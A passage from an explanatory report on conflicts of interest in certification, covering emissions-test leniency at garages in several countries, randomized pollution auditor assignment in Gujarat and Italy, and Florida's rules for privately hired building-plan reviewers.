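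By August nearly half of all life insurers' bonds were privately placed, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook*. In September the NAIC defended its supervision of insurers' private credit in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Claims Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). The same day, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* that the NAIC was planning new checks on ratings, on how insurers value these assets, and on the offshore reinsurers that take over some of the risk.

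## Vehicle emissions tests at garages that also sell repairs

A garage that sells repairs can profit from failing a car, because the owner then needs a repair before the car can pass, whereas a rating agency has little to gain from giving a bond a bad grade. The same garage may also want to pass a car that pollutes too much, so that its owner comes back for the next test. Because governments collect the results, economists have studied tens of millions of these tests.

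Many governments require an emissions test, or smog check, before an owner can renew a car's registration. The relying parties are the people who breathe the exhaust. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) describes California's system in 1992. Most drivers needed a certificate every two years and whenever a car changed owners. They could take the car to any licensed garage, service station or dealer, and they paid the fee, which ranged from $19.76 to $65 among 29 firms in one part of Fresno. An inspector measured the exhaust with a probe and then checked the emission controls under the bonnet, and the car had to pass both parts.

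Inspectors were usually also mechanics, and most firms tied part of their pay to how much work they completed. More than 90 percent of cars that failed were retested at the same firm, usually on the same day, so a failure often brought the firm a repair job as well. Owners got almost nothing from the test or the repair except the certificate. Hubbard found little evidence that the repairs lowered emissions for long.

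### Lenient garages and returning drivers in California

Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, used records of individual tests to find out whether private inspectors helped cars pass. He compared their results with those of roadside tests that state officials gave to about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year, which had no consequences for the drivers. Among similar cars, private inspectors cut the share that failed from about 40 percent to about 20 percent.

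Honest testing could explain some of that gap, since an owner who expects a test may have the car tuned first. Two other patterns are harder to explain that way. Dealers were no more lenient than state officials with late-model cars whose emissions repairs were under warranty. The manufacturer paid for those repairs, so owners had less reason to mind a failure and dealers less reason to prevent one. Chain stores such as Sears and Pep Boys, where an inspector gains little personally from one customer's loyalty, also failed far more cars than independent garages, after allowing for the type of car.

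Hubbard then examined whether drivers rewarded leniency. He took 7,519 cars that visited the 29 Fresno firms in the autumn of 1992 and found 1990 results for 2,704 of them. Among cars that had used one of the 29 firms both times, 71.7 percent of those that passed in 1990 returned to the same firm, compared with 55.9 percent of those that failed. After adjusting for price, type of garage and other differences, he estimated the chances of returning at 70 and 54 percent, so a pass made a driver about 30 percent more likely to come back. Both rates are somewhat too high because the data omit drivers who left the area's garages altogether.

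Drivers who switched garages after a failure chose similar garages to drivers who switched after a pass. This suggests that they were not switching because they had learned their car was dirty and wanted a garage that suits older cars. Newcomers to the county were no more likely to fail than other drivers, so people who move often did not seem to drive dirtier cars.

Drivers also avoided garages with high overall failure rates, although the state did not publish those rates. Hubbard estimates that failing one more car a month eventually cost the average firm $97.69 a month in test revenue and $46.71 in profit. For the profit figure, he assumes that firms set prices to maximise their short-run profit, which four of the 29 did not appear to do. He notes that a garage might earn a similar amount from one more emissions repair. At the margin, a garage would then gain about as much by passing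 a doubtful car as by failing it. Garages reached that balance while passing about half of the cars that should have failed.

### Competition and leniency in New York

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 New York facilities from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the fee at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on the price of a test. They counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks.

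Each additional competitor raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since 7 percent of cars failed, this means about one in 80 failures became a pass. The first competitor had roughly three times the effect of an average one.

These effects are small, but they appeared only where a garage could lose the customer. Police departments, universities and utilities ran 442 facilities that tested only their own vehicles, and nearby competitors made no difference to how lenient these facilities were. If areas with more competing garages had better mechanics or cleaner cars, the fleet facilities there should have passed more cars too. Competition also had no detectable effect on leniency toward luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

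Bennett and colleagues' estimates only partly support their argument that new garages lead a "race to the bottom". With each additional competitor, the pass rate rose four times as much at new garages as at established ones. But with no competitors nearby, new garages' pass rate was almost one percentage point lower. On these estimates, a new garage was more lenient than its established competitors only if at least five of them were within two blocks, and the average garage had fewer than two competitors that close.

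New York's rules also limited what a garage could earn by failing a car. The owner could take it elsewhere for the repair and the retest, and an owner who had spent $450 on repairs and still failed could get a one-year exemption. Bennett and colleagues give 50 percent as a typical gross margin, so $450 of repairs would earn a garage $225. They conclude that such short-term gains "pale[] in comparison" with the income from regular servicing, which could cost the owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee more than $2,200 a year.

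The comparison is closer than that, because a failure drives away only some customers. Bennett and colleagues found that a failure made owners 11 percent less likely to return the next year. Suppose a failure lowers the chance of keeping the Jeep's owner by 10 percentage points. The garage then loses an expected $110 of gross profit a year, so leniency takes just over two years to earn more than a $225 repair. It takes less time if the owner might have the repair done elsewhere.

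### Inspectors who change employer

New York garages paid inspectors almost entirely by the hour, so an inspector had little direct reason to please a driver. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, tested whether leniency comes from the inspector or the garage, using more than three million tests from 2003 and 2004 in the urban areas of a large northern state. Of the 14,766 inspectors, 1,104 worked for more than one garage in that period.

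Pierce and Snyder measured each garage's leniency from the results of its other inspectors, then compared each of the 1,104 inspectors with himself at different garages. When an inspector moved to a garage whose pass rate was 10 percent higher, his own rate rose by about 1.8 percent. The change came almost immediately, which suggests that he followed a rule or an instruction rather than gradually absorbing a culture. The change was more than three times as large at big garages as at small ones.

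Pierce and Snyder caution that they did not run a randomized experiment, and the same pattern would appear if inspectors chose lenient employers because they already planned to become more lenient. The employer's influence on inspectors who move also leaves most of the difference between garages unexplained. Inspectors seem to keep much of their own standard when they change employers, and those who did the most tests changed least.

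### Bribes in Mexico City

A bribe for a pass works like a fee charged only when the car passes. *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva, 2012) examines all 80 test centres in Mexico's Federal District in 2003, when private firms owned all but three. The government required cameras in the centres, and the test equipment sent exhaust readings straight to a computer, so technicians could not type in a better number. In 2002, newspaper reporters still obtained certificates for a polluting car at six of the seven centres they tried by paying a tip of $5 to $40.

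Technicians who took bribes usually recorded a clean car's emissions under a dirty car's registration. Two readings from the same car are more alike than readings from two different cars, so Oliva looked for consecutive results that were too similar given the differences between the registered cars. He found evidence of cheating at 63 of the 80 centres.

This test identified centres but not individual cheats. To estimate how many drivers paid bribes, Oliva used the centres with little sign of cheating to calculate how often each kind of car should pass, then compared that with results across the city. At least 9.6 percent of old-car owners appear to have paid a bribe, averaging about $20. The published version, Oliva (2015), gives the same figures. The official fee was about $16, so a technician could take more in a bribe than the centre charged for the test.

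Drivers could also get an undeserved pass legally, even at a single honest station, by trying again. Every second retest was free, and a car's emissions vary from one test to the next. If a car has a 40 percent chance of passing each time, it has a 78 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Oliva cites evidence from Phoenix, where 32 percent of the cars that passed on their second attempt would have failed an immediate third test.

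Stricter testing may not be worth its cost. Oliva estimates that ending bribery and charging more for retests would have prevented 1,443 tons of pollution and produced $1.5 million in benefits from lower mortality, but would have cost car owners about $3.7 million.

### Stations that may not sell repairs

One possible remedy is to forbid test stations from repairing cars. A test-only station cannot fail a car to sell a repair, and it has no future repair business to protect by being lenient. Chile and Sweden have such rules, but stations in both countries became more lenient when they faced more competition.

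Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, describe Chilean inspection stations that are barred from repairing cars, selling parts or advertising. The government sets the number of firms in each town and awards ten-year concessions to the lowest bidders, who charge between $12 and $30 to inspect a light vehicle. Between 2015 and 2024, the government added competitors in 13 markets outside the capital, Santiago. Barahona and colleagues used more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to compare the same vehicle at the same station before and after a competitor arrived.

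The existing stations' pass rate on the smog check rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, so they failed about half as many cars as before. Their pass rate on the safety check rose by a similar amount. The increases began about six months before the new station opened, perhaps because the existing stations wanted a reputation for easy passes before it arrived. The estimates are smaller and less certain without an adjustment for each station's own long-term trend, but the timing of the rise is hard to explain without competition.

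Most of the effect came from the first competitor. Barahona and colleagues use this to explain the small New York estimates. Most garages there already had competitors within driving distance, so another garage two blocks away changed little. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they also found almost no effect, although other evidence pointed to widespread cheating there.

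Chilean stations lose only the inspection fee when a driver goes elsewhere, yet that was enough to lead to leniency. Separating tests from repairs removes a reason to fail good cars, but stations still have a reason to pass bad ones as long as drivers can choose where to go.

Monitors near the affected markets recorded about 20 percent more fine-particle pollution after a competing station opened. That is a large increase for a change that affected a small share of cars. The government usually added stations because a town had gained cars, and the extra traffic may account for part of the increase.

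Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each market to one operator, chosen by competitive tender, as Ireland, Portugal and Spain already do. They roughly estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31.3 percent higher than they would be under single operators. Without smog checks, emissions would be 55.5 percent higher than under single operators, so on these figures leniency forfeits more than half of the reduction the tests could achieve. Where a monopoly is politically impossible, they suggest assigning each driver to a station and making those who want to switch pay a tax or buy a permit from another driver. Under either plan, drivers would still pay for the test but would have less power to punish a station for failing them.

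Sweden provides a test under quite different conditions, since its firms can compete on price rather than leniency and the country has a strong record of obeying regulations. A state-controlled company inspected every car until July 2010, when the government opened the market. According to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021), parliament expected lower prices, more choice and continued high standards of road safety and environmental control. Across 22.5 million inspections between July 2010 and August 2015, stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. The pattern held when economists compared each station with itself over time, and when they used a municipality's population to predict how many competitors a station would have.

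Nearby competitors matter because drivers dislike travelling for a test. Habte (2018), in *Deregulation, choice and competition in the motor vehicle inspection market*, estimates that Swedish owners would pay 41 kronor more, about 9 percent of the average price, to avoid travelling an extra kilometre.

A test-only station may still gain from a failure if it charges for the retest. Suppose that n identical stations stand at equal distances around a ring road, and that drivers know how often each one fails cars. A station makes a profit of m on each test and g on each retest, for which it charges r. Driving once around the ring costs t. If every station picks the failure rate σ that earns it the most, then

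σ = t/(n·r) − m/g.

If t is $40, r is $20, m is $2 and g is $10, four competing stations will each fail 30 percent of cars, while eight will each fail 5 percent. A station with few competitors fails extra cars to collect retest fees, while one with many passes nearly everybody to attract customers. The formula does not include the condition of the cars, so adding competitors can turn unneeded work into leniency but can make the test accurate only by luck.

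### Why car repair goes the other way

Although mechanics seldom fail a car without cause, they do sell unneeded repairs. *Many Consumers Do Not Trust Auto Mechanics*, from the Maine Policy Institute, an advocacy group, describes a study in which a researcher took a well-maintained 13-year-old Subaru Legacy to 40 garages. Two expert mechanics inspected the car before each visit, so the researcher knew what it needed. The garages often recommended unnecessary work and often missed necessary work.

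The researcher sometimes posed as a one-time customer and sometimes as one who might return, but the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the mechanics' advice. In Fresno, by contrast, the risk of losing a driver's business seems to have been a main reason inspectors passed cars.

The difference is probably due to what the customer can see. Drivers know immediately whether their car has passed, so they can reward the garage that passed it. Repairs are a credence good, meaning that customers often can't tell, even afterwards, whether they needed the work. A mechanic therefore gets little credit for giving a regular customer honest advice and is unlikely to lose that customer by inventing a fault.

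Drivers can also go to another garage more easily after a test than after a repair quote. A New York driver who doubted a failure could pay another garage $11 or $27 for a second test, whereas a second opinion on a repair takes another mechanic's time. The waiver limits also capped what a garage could earn from a failed test, while ordinary repair bills have no such cap.

Inspectors also find it harder to fail a clean car than to pass a dirty one. Pierce and Snyder point out that a false emissions failure requires adding pollutants to the reading. They think false failures are easier in safety inspections, which rely mostly on what the inspector sees, and that garages serving passing travellers have the strongest motive to report them. In a Pennsylvania study described by the Maine Policy Institute, researchers planted 13 defects in a new car and had many garages inspect it. On average, the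 mechanics found five and reported two that did not exist. They may have missed defects more through haste than leniency, but the car's owner would have paid for unneeded work and still driven away in an unsafe vehicle.

Competition also affects repairs and emissions tests differently, because it pushes garages toward what customers want, which is a fair bill for repairs and an easy pass on tests. Rasch and Waibel (2015) analysed a nationwide check of garages by the German Automobile Association and found that garages in more competitive areas were less likely to overcharge. Garages that were in financial trouble or had little concern for their reputation were more likely to do so.

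Pass rates cannot rule out unneeded failures. If a garage wrongly passes ten cars and wrongly fails two, its pass rate reflects only the eight extra passes. The emissions studies show that garages wrongly passed more cars than they wrongly failed, but provide little evidence of how many owners paid to repair a car that should have passed.

### When the car's own computer took over the measuring

Tailpipe tests left much to the inspector's discretion, and inspectors could make temporary adjustments that let a car pass without being repaired. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that the number of cars at each emissions level dropped sharply at the legal limit, as though inspectors had adjusted cars to come in just under it. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

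From 2004, New York tested cars built in 1996 or later by reading their diagnostic computers. The computer monitors the engine and emission controls. When it detects a fault, it stores a code and turns on the check-engine light. It also records whether it has completed each of its three to six self-checks. A car fails if the light is on or if too many self-checks are incomplete. Bennett and colleagues report that the new test was quicker and cheaper and left the inspector much less discretion. Federal regulators made this kind of test one of the main conditions for letting Missouri hand over its testing to private garages.

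Inspectors soon turned to new forms of fraud. Some submitted data from a car that would pass in place of the customer's. Others tested cars whose computers had lost the record of a fault and had not yet had time to detect it again. In Atlanta, inspectors used substituted data to pass 1,400 deficient cars in five months.

The guidelines allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, which made it harder for garages to exploit missing fault records there. In New York, each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point and had almost no effect on that of the newer cars. A computer did the measuring for both groups, so automation alone did not stop garages from competing through leniency, and the design of the test also mattered. The newer group also included nearly new cars, which seldom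 fail and so gave garages less opportunity to be lenient. This may explain part of the difference.

Pass rates rose with each newer model year except 2001, when they fell sharply. Bennett and colleagues estimate that the stricter rule for newer cars lowered pass rates by about 3 percentage points. Some of the additional failures must have been cars that garages could no longer pass by cheating, but others would have been sound cars whose computers had restarted after a legitimate repair or a dead battery. The owners of these sound cars had to drive about 50 miles and come back, which is unneeded work that the rule created.

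### Finding suspicious stations in the data

Computerised testing also gives regulators a detailed record of every station. The simplest analysis compares a station's pass rate with the rate expected for its mix of cars. It is hard to decide how large a gap is suspicious, because a station that tests few cars may have an unusual month by chance. Pierce and Snyder therefore drew cars at random from the whole market and assigned them to imaginary stations of the same sizes as the real ones, so that any differences among the imaginary stations came from luck.

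Pass rates varied more among the real stations than among the imaginary ones in all 25 repetitions. Pierce and Snyder also stress that a third of the real stations lay more than one standard deviation from the centre of the chance results. This is less convincing than the wider variation, because about a third of cases fall that far from the centre of any bell curve.

Comparing stations with one another to detect fraud works badly when most of them cheat. Pierce and Snyder believe that even the average station in their data committed minor to moderate fraud, so some of the stations that looked unusually strict may have been honest. In Chile, according to Barahona and colleagues, inspectors struggle to single out a lenient station once its rivals have similar pass rates. Regulators need to compare results with a benchmark from outside the market, such as California's random roadside tests,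 or look for patterns that honest testing would rarely produce, such as the repeated readings in Mexico City.

Sweden and California both use data analysis to supervise inspection stations. The Swedish Transport Agency's *Market supervision of the vehicle inspection market* describes a team of six officials, of whom four mainly visit stations and two mainly analyse results from a shared database. California adopted a reform that incorporates measures of station quality. Sanders and Sandler found that better stations may reduce some pollutants further, but only through repairs to faulty older cars, which are a shrinking share of cars on the road.

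Regulators still have to follow analysis with penalties. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010. Those audits and complaints from drivers led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109, or about one sanction for every 40 audits. Maine's police received 559 complaints about inspection stations in 2013 and suspended 37 stations and 78 technicians, according to the Maine Policy Institute. Chile's inspectors filed 76,255 reports on station visits between 2014 and 2025, and by 2024 every station was sending its results to the government in real time. Yet Barahona and colleagues count only three concessions that the government ended in the past ten years for issuing certificates without inspecting vehicles.

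## A randomized trial of who pays pollution auditors

Most of the economists who studied garages could only observe the existing market. In a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the pollution regulator randomly chose about half of the eligible factories in two regions and changed how those factories' auditors got their work and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

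### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and boiler exhaust, and reported to both the plant and the board.

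The rules required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off an auditor for a false report. But many auditors were evidently skipping some of the required samples. Taking and analysing all of them at a typical textile plant costs about 40,000 rupees, yet plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that stayed in the old system during the trial reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.

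Duflo and colleagues checked these auditors' reports by having engineering colleges repeat the measurements at some of the plants in the old system. The legal limit for particles in boiler exhaust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit and that 73 percent had readings between 75 and 100 percent of it. The colleges found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

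The colleges did not find the same cluster of readings just below the limit. They would have found it if plants had cleaned up only as much as the law requires, or if the regulator had set the limit where most plants could just meet it. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors made some clean plants look dirtier than they were. Writing down a number that just passed cost less than measuring a good one. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

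### Four changes to the auditor's job

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The 240 control plants kept the old system. The other 233 had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random from the certified firms that had volunteered.

These auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool raised for the study. They knew that engineering colleges would repeat a random 20 percent of their readings. College staff visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the first year, the researchers specified no penalty for inaccurate work.

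In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They then averaged these differences separately for water and air pollutants and combined the two averages:

Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air)/2.

An auditor whose water readings were on average 0.4 standard deviations too low, and whose air readings were 0.2 too low, would score −0.3. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the formula penalises consistent bias more than random carelessness. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

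### More honest reports and less pollution

False reports of compliance fell by 81 percent, from about 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. Auditors in the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and the new system cut that error by nearly 70 percent. The assigned auditors' readings still averaged slightly below the back-checks, so they had not become too strict. They also still invented some numbers. For particles, 39 percent of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks at the same plants.

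In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system, so better auditors do not explain the change. Vehicle inspectors similarly became more lenient when they moved to a lenient garage, but in the audit trial the researchers assigned the working conditions at random.

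The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air was too small to distinguish from zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the overall reduction at 28 percent.

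The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The board's penalties help explain why. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, so very dirty plants had much more to fear from an honest report. A few control plants with extremely high readings also account for part of the estimated effect. When the economists capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect fell by almost half, to 0.11 standard deviations.

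Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300. They caution that the costs include only part of what plants spent on reducing pollution, and that the estimated value of cleaner air and water may not apply to Gujarat.

### Which change made auditors honest

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor despite back-checks. If auditors were assigned at random but not checked, a plant could still pay one privately for a good report. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover laboratory tests would have reason to skip them.

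The bonus for accuracy began only after the first year, which offers some evidence about the effect of that part of the package. Auditors had already reported higher pollution under the new system in the first year. Their reported figures then declined from season to season, perhaps because plants were becoming cleaner or because auditors had noticed that nobody punished them. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control plants. The plants had no obvious reason to become dirtier then, so the jump suggests that auditors had still been reporting too little.

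This comparison is weaker than the main one because every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time. The researchers also used the first year's readings to show auditors how the scoring worked, and they drew new assignments for the second year. Either change could have contributed to the jump.

Back-checks may have mattered too. Late in the second year, the colleges began measuring at control plants. Audit firms that had recently had a control plant checked became more accurate at other control plants, probably because they realised that checks were now possible under the old system as well.

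The higher fee alone doesn't seem to explain the results, although auditors in the new system earned almost twice the usual price. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had previously measured nothing would have to spend another 26,000 rupees on travel, sampling and analysis to do the job properly, but the new system paid only 21,000 more. Unless caught, an auditor who took the higher fee and kept inventing numbers would have made more money than an honest one.

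A good fee may still have supported the other changes, because it gave auditors more to lose if the board struck them off. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. The accuracy bonus was also too small to explain honest work by itself. The highest and lowest pay differed by 17,500 rupees, while an auditor could save 26,000 by measuring nothing. The bonus could have been enough to motivate auditors who already took most of their samples, but the others probably also feared losing future work.

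### Random auditors and random inspections

Although random assignment worked for auditors, choosing plants at random for extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. The same economists tested this in an overlapping experiment with the board's own inspectors, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random.

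The board normally concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the worst might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues report that, in simulations based on the experiment, inspections the board targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) attribute this difference to random inspections missing the extreme polluters, who bear most of the penalties.

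Random assignment helps break the tie between an auditor and a client, but a regulator that wants to find violations should use what it knows about where they are. The board did not know much, and the economists conclude that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. Reliable audits could supply some of the information it lacked.

### What Gujarat and India adopted

Since March 2015, Gujarat's regular audit system has used software to assign auditors to plants at random, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can influence the choice. J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed fee for the audit, and it does not mention random back-checks or accuracy bonuses in the new system.

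Gujarat's version therefore differs from the one in the trial. Plants pay the auditors again, but they cannot choose their auditor or negotiate the price, so auditors still have little reason to fear losing a client. However, the trial had no group of assigned auditors who worked without back-checks, so it cannot show how accurate such auditors would be.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require a random method for assigning auditors to projects. The Environment Audit Rules, dated 29 August 2025, leave the fees to later guidelines. They also bar auditors from checking their own work or having a financial interest in the project. But another clause says an auditor's duties include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. If companies can use that clause to choose their own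 auditors, those audits will have the old conflict of interest.

The rules have also drawn criticism over who holds authority and how much the public can see, including in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. In March 2026 the government chose the National Productivity Council, a public body, to run the scheme. In late May the council was still promising that application forms for auditors would be available soon.

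### Assigned auditors in Italian towns

Italy has tried random assignment on a much larger scale. Its municipalities must have professional auditors review their budgets, and mayors could choose those auditors until a reform in August 2011 introduced a random draw. The draw took effect in each town when the current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with towns that had not yet switched.

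Before the reform, 31 percent of auditors lived in the town they audited, and 57 percent were reappointed for a second term. Both shares fell to about 1 percent or less. Towns with a randomly assigned auditor increased their net budget surpluses by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent. They did this mainly by collecting property tax from more of the people and buildings that owed it, and they did not cut spending.

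The prospect of reappointment seems to have been part of the problem. The reform had a larger effect where the outgoing auditor was in a first term, and could still hope for a second, than where the auditor was already in a second. It also worked better where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. These results fit the idea that auditors are lenient toward clients who can keep or dismiss them, though personal ties clearly mattered as well. In December 2019, large municipalities persuaded the government to let them choose the head of the audit committee again.

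### Whether assigned auditors become careless

Assigning auditors to plants removes the reward for good service, so an auditor may become slow or careless. We can judge how much that reward mattered by looking at Gujarat's old system, where plants could choose a good auditor if they wanted one.

In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that control plants had hired. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, but a few were close to accurate. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12 percent more per audit than one at the 25th, although with only 17 firms this difference could easily be due to chance. Plants with the more accurate auditors also faced 22 percent fewer costly penalties. The economists suggest that relatively clean plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator they had little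 to hide.

Assigning auditors takes that option away from clean plants, which is a real loss. It also means that auditors can no longer win a plant's business by doing good work. But that reward had produced few honest auditors, and most plants wanted low readings more than accurate ones. The new system still gave better results on average. Paying auditors for accuracy can also replace part of the lost reward. An American plan to assign credit raters, which was never adopted, would have done this by sending more work to accurate agencies.

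An assigned auditor may still go easy on a plant in the hope of a consulting contract. Many of Gujarat's auditors sell consulting, and 44 percent of control plants hired an environmental consultant in 2010, at an average cost of about 34,000 rupees, more than the usual price of an audit.

The Italian evidence on competence is mixed. In small towns, most of the improvement came where the auditor drawn was new to municipal work, so a lack of local experience did not prevent better oversight. But Vannutelli finds that the reform worked better when auditors had more expertise, and suggests there may be a trade-off between avoiding bias and keeping useful knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in work such as financial auditing, where it takes time to learn a client's books.

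Neither study measured how long audits took. Plants in Gujarat submitted reports at similar rates under both systems, about 70 percent a year, so assigning auditors did not noticeably prevent audits from being completed. But these were annual reports with a fixed deadline, and a slow auditor did not stop a factory from operating. Delay would matter much more to an applicant who cannot start work until the screener has finished.

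## Building plans reviewed by firms and software the builder hires

A builder usually cannot start work until somebody has checked the plans against the building code and the city has issued a permit. The reviewer reads the drawings, lists anything that is missing or breaks the code, and returns them to the applicant, who corrects them and submits them again. Each exchange is called a round. The people who rely on this review are those who will live or work in the building, its neighbours and its later buyers.

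According to the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, which describes a test of plan-checking software, a typical application for a townhouse or other small residential project goes through 2.6 rounds of intake screening, when staff check that it is complete, and then 3.7 rounds of plan review, when about six teams check the design. Each round takes about a month. City employees order these rounds and do not keep a fee for them, so an applicant can face many rounds even when no reviewer profits.

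A city that falls behind on reviewing building plans can hire a private firm to do it. The firm depends on the city for future work, so the applicant has little influence over it. Some states instead let the applicant hire the reviewer, which gives the applicant more influence. In the newest arrangement, the applicant's reviewer uses software for some of the checking.

### Florida's private providers

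Florida has let owners hire their own reviewers since 2002. The current rules are in section 553.791 of the state's statutes, *Alternative plans review and inspection* (Florida Senate, 2026), and the latest changes took effect on 1 July 2026. An owner may choose a private provider at any time and pay it directly. The provider must be a licensed engineer, architect or building code administrator, and may not review a building that it or its firm designed or built.

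Owners who use private providers also pay the city less. On commercial projects, the city must reduce the part of its permit fee that covers plan review or inspections by at least 25 percent, or by half if private providers do all the plan review and all the inspections. A city that does not make this reduction may not charge any fee for the project. Cities may not discourage owners from using private providers.

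When a provider finds that plans comply, it swears an affidavit that it reviewed them and that, to the best of its knowledge and belief, they meet the code. It may use software for a single-trade review, which covers one kind of work, such as wiring, plumbing, solar panels or a new roof without structural changes. The statute sets no accuracy standard for the software and does not require the city to approve it. A licensed person must still swear that they reviewed the plans, but the statute does not specify how much of the software's work they have to repeat.

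The city then may not review the plans for compliance with the building code, but it still checks them against local ordinances and flood rules. It generally has ten business days to point out incomplete paperwork, or five for single-trade reviews of one- and two-family houses. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the permit as approved.

Other clauses let the city object in some cases. If an engineer or architect has sealed the affidavit, the building official must either issue the permit or list the specific features that violate the code. The official may also deny a permit for plans that do not comply, though the wording may limit this to immediate threats to safety. An official who happens to notice a missing handrail can apparently object to it, but may not search the plans for such problems. The statute does not define how closely an official can look at the plans before it counts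 as a review.

### What the Florida rules do to a reviewer's incentives

A wrong pass is profitable when s·V > p·D. Florida's rules make s, the chance that a failed client leaves, high because an owner can replace a provider even after the project has begun, just by updating a notice to the city. The value of future business, V, depends on the client. A homeowner with a new water heater may never need the provider again, but a company that builds hundreds of houses a year could supply much of the provider's income. Providers should therefore be most tempted to be lenient with large builders.

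The statute does not regulate the provider's fee, so it does not itself forbid a fee that is due only if the plans are approved. Such a fee would give the provider another reward for wrongly approving plans, which is the F in F + s·V > p·D.

Audits do little to raise p, the chance of discovery. A city may audit the same provider or firm no more than four times a year, unless the official finds an immediate threat to safety, and must give at least five business days' notice. Audits therefore cannot come as a surprise, although the Town of Lake Park's *HB 803 as it relates to PRIVATE PROVIDERS* describes them as "random audits". The statute defines an audit as confirming that the provider did the work and completed the forms, and bars the official from repeating the review, so audits do not serve as back-checks.

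Even a much stronger kind of audit would have little effect at that frequency. Suppose a firm reviews 1,000 projects a year, each of its four audits covers one project, and an audit always catches a wrong pass. A wrong pass then has a 0.4 percent chance of being caught. If s is 0.3 and the client's future business is worth $1,000, the penalty must exceed $75,000 to deter a wrong pass. For a large builder whose business is worth $50,000, it must exceed $3.75 million.

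A city inspector who visits the site may also see a fault that the plan reviewer missed. But the city can require an owner who uses a private provider for plan review to use one for inspections too, which would remove this check.

The penalty, D, comes mainly from lawsuits and professional discipline. Providers must carry liability insurance of at least $1 million per occurrence and $2 million in total for projects that cost up to $5 million, and twice as much for larger ones. Insurance helps injured people collect damages, but the insurer, not the provider, pays much of the claim. The provider still risks higher premiums and the loss of its licence. The oath deters deliberate lies more than misplaced trust, because a provider who trusts lax software can swear it honestly.

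The freedom to switch providers encourages leniency, but it also discourages unneeded rounds because it raises t, the chance that an annoyed applicant leaves. An owner waiting to build will quickly notice a slow or fussy provider. Switching is harder partway through a review, however, because a new provider may have to start again.

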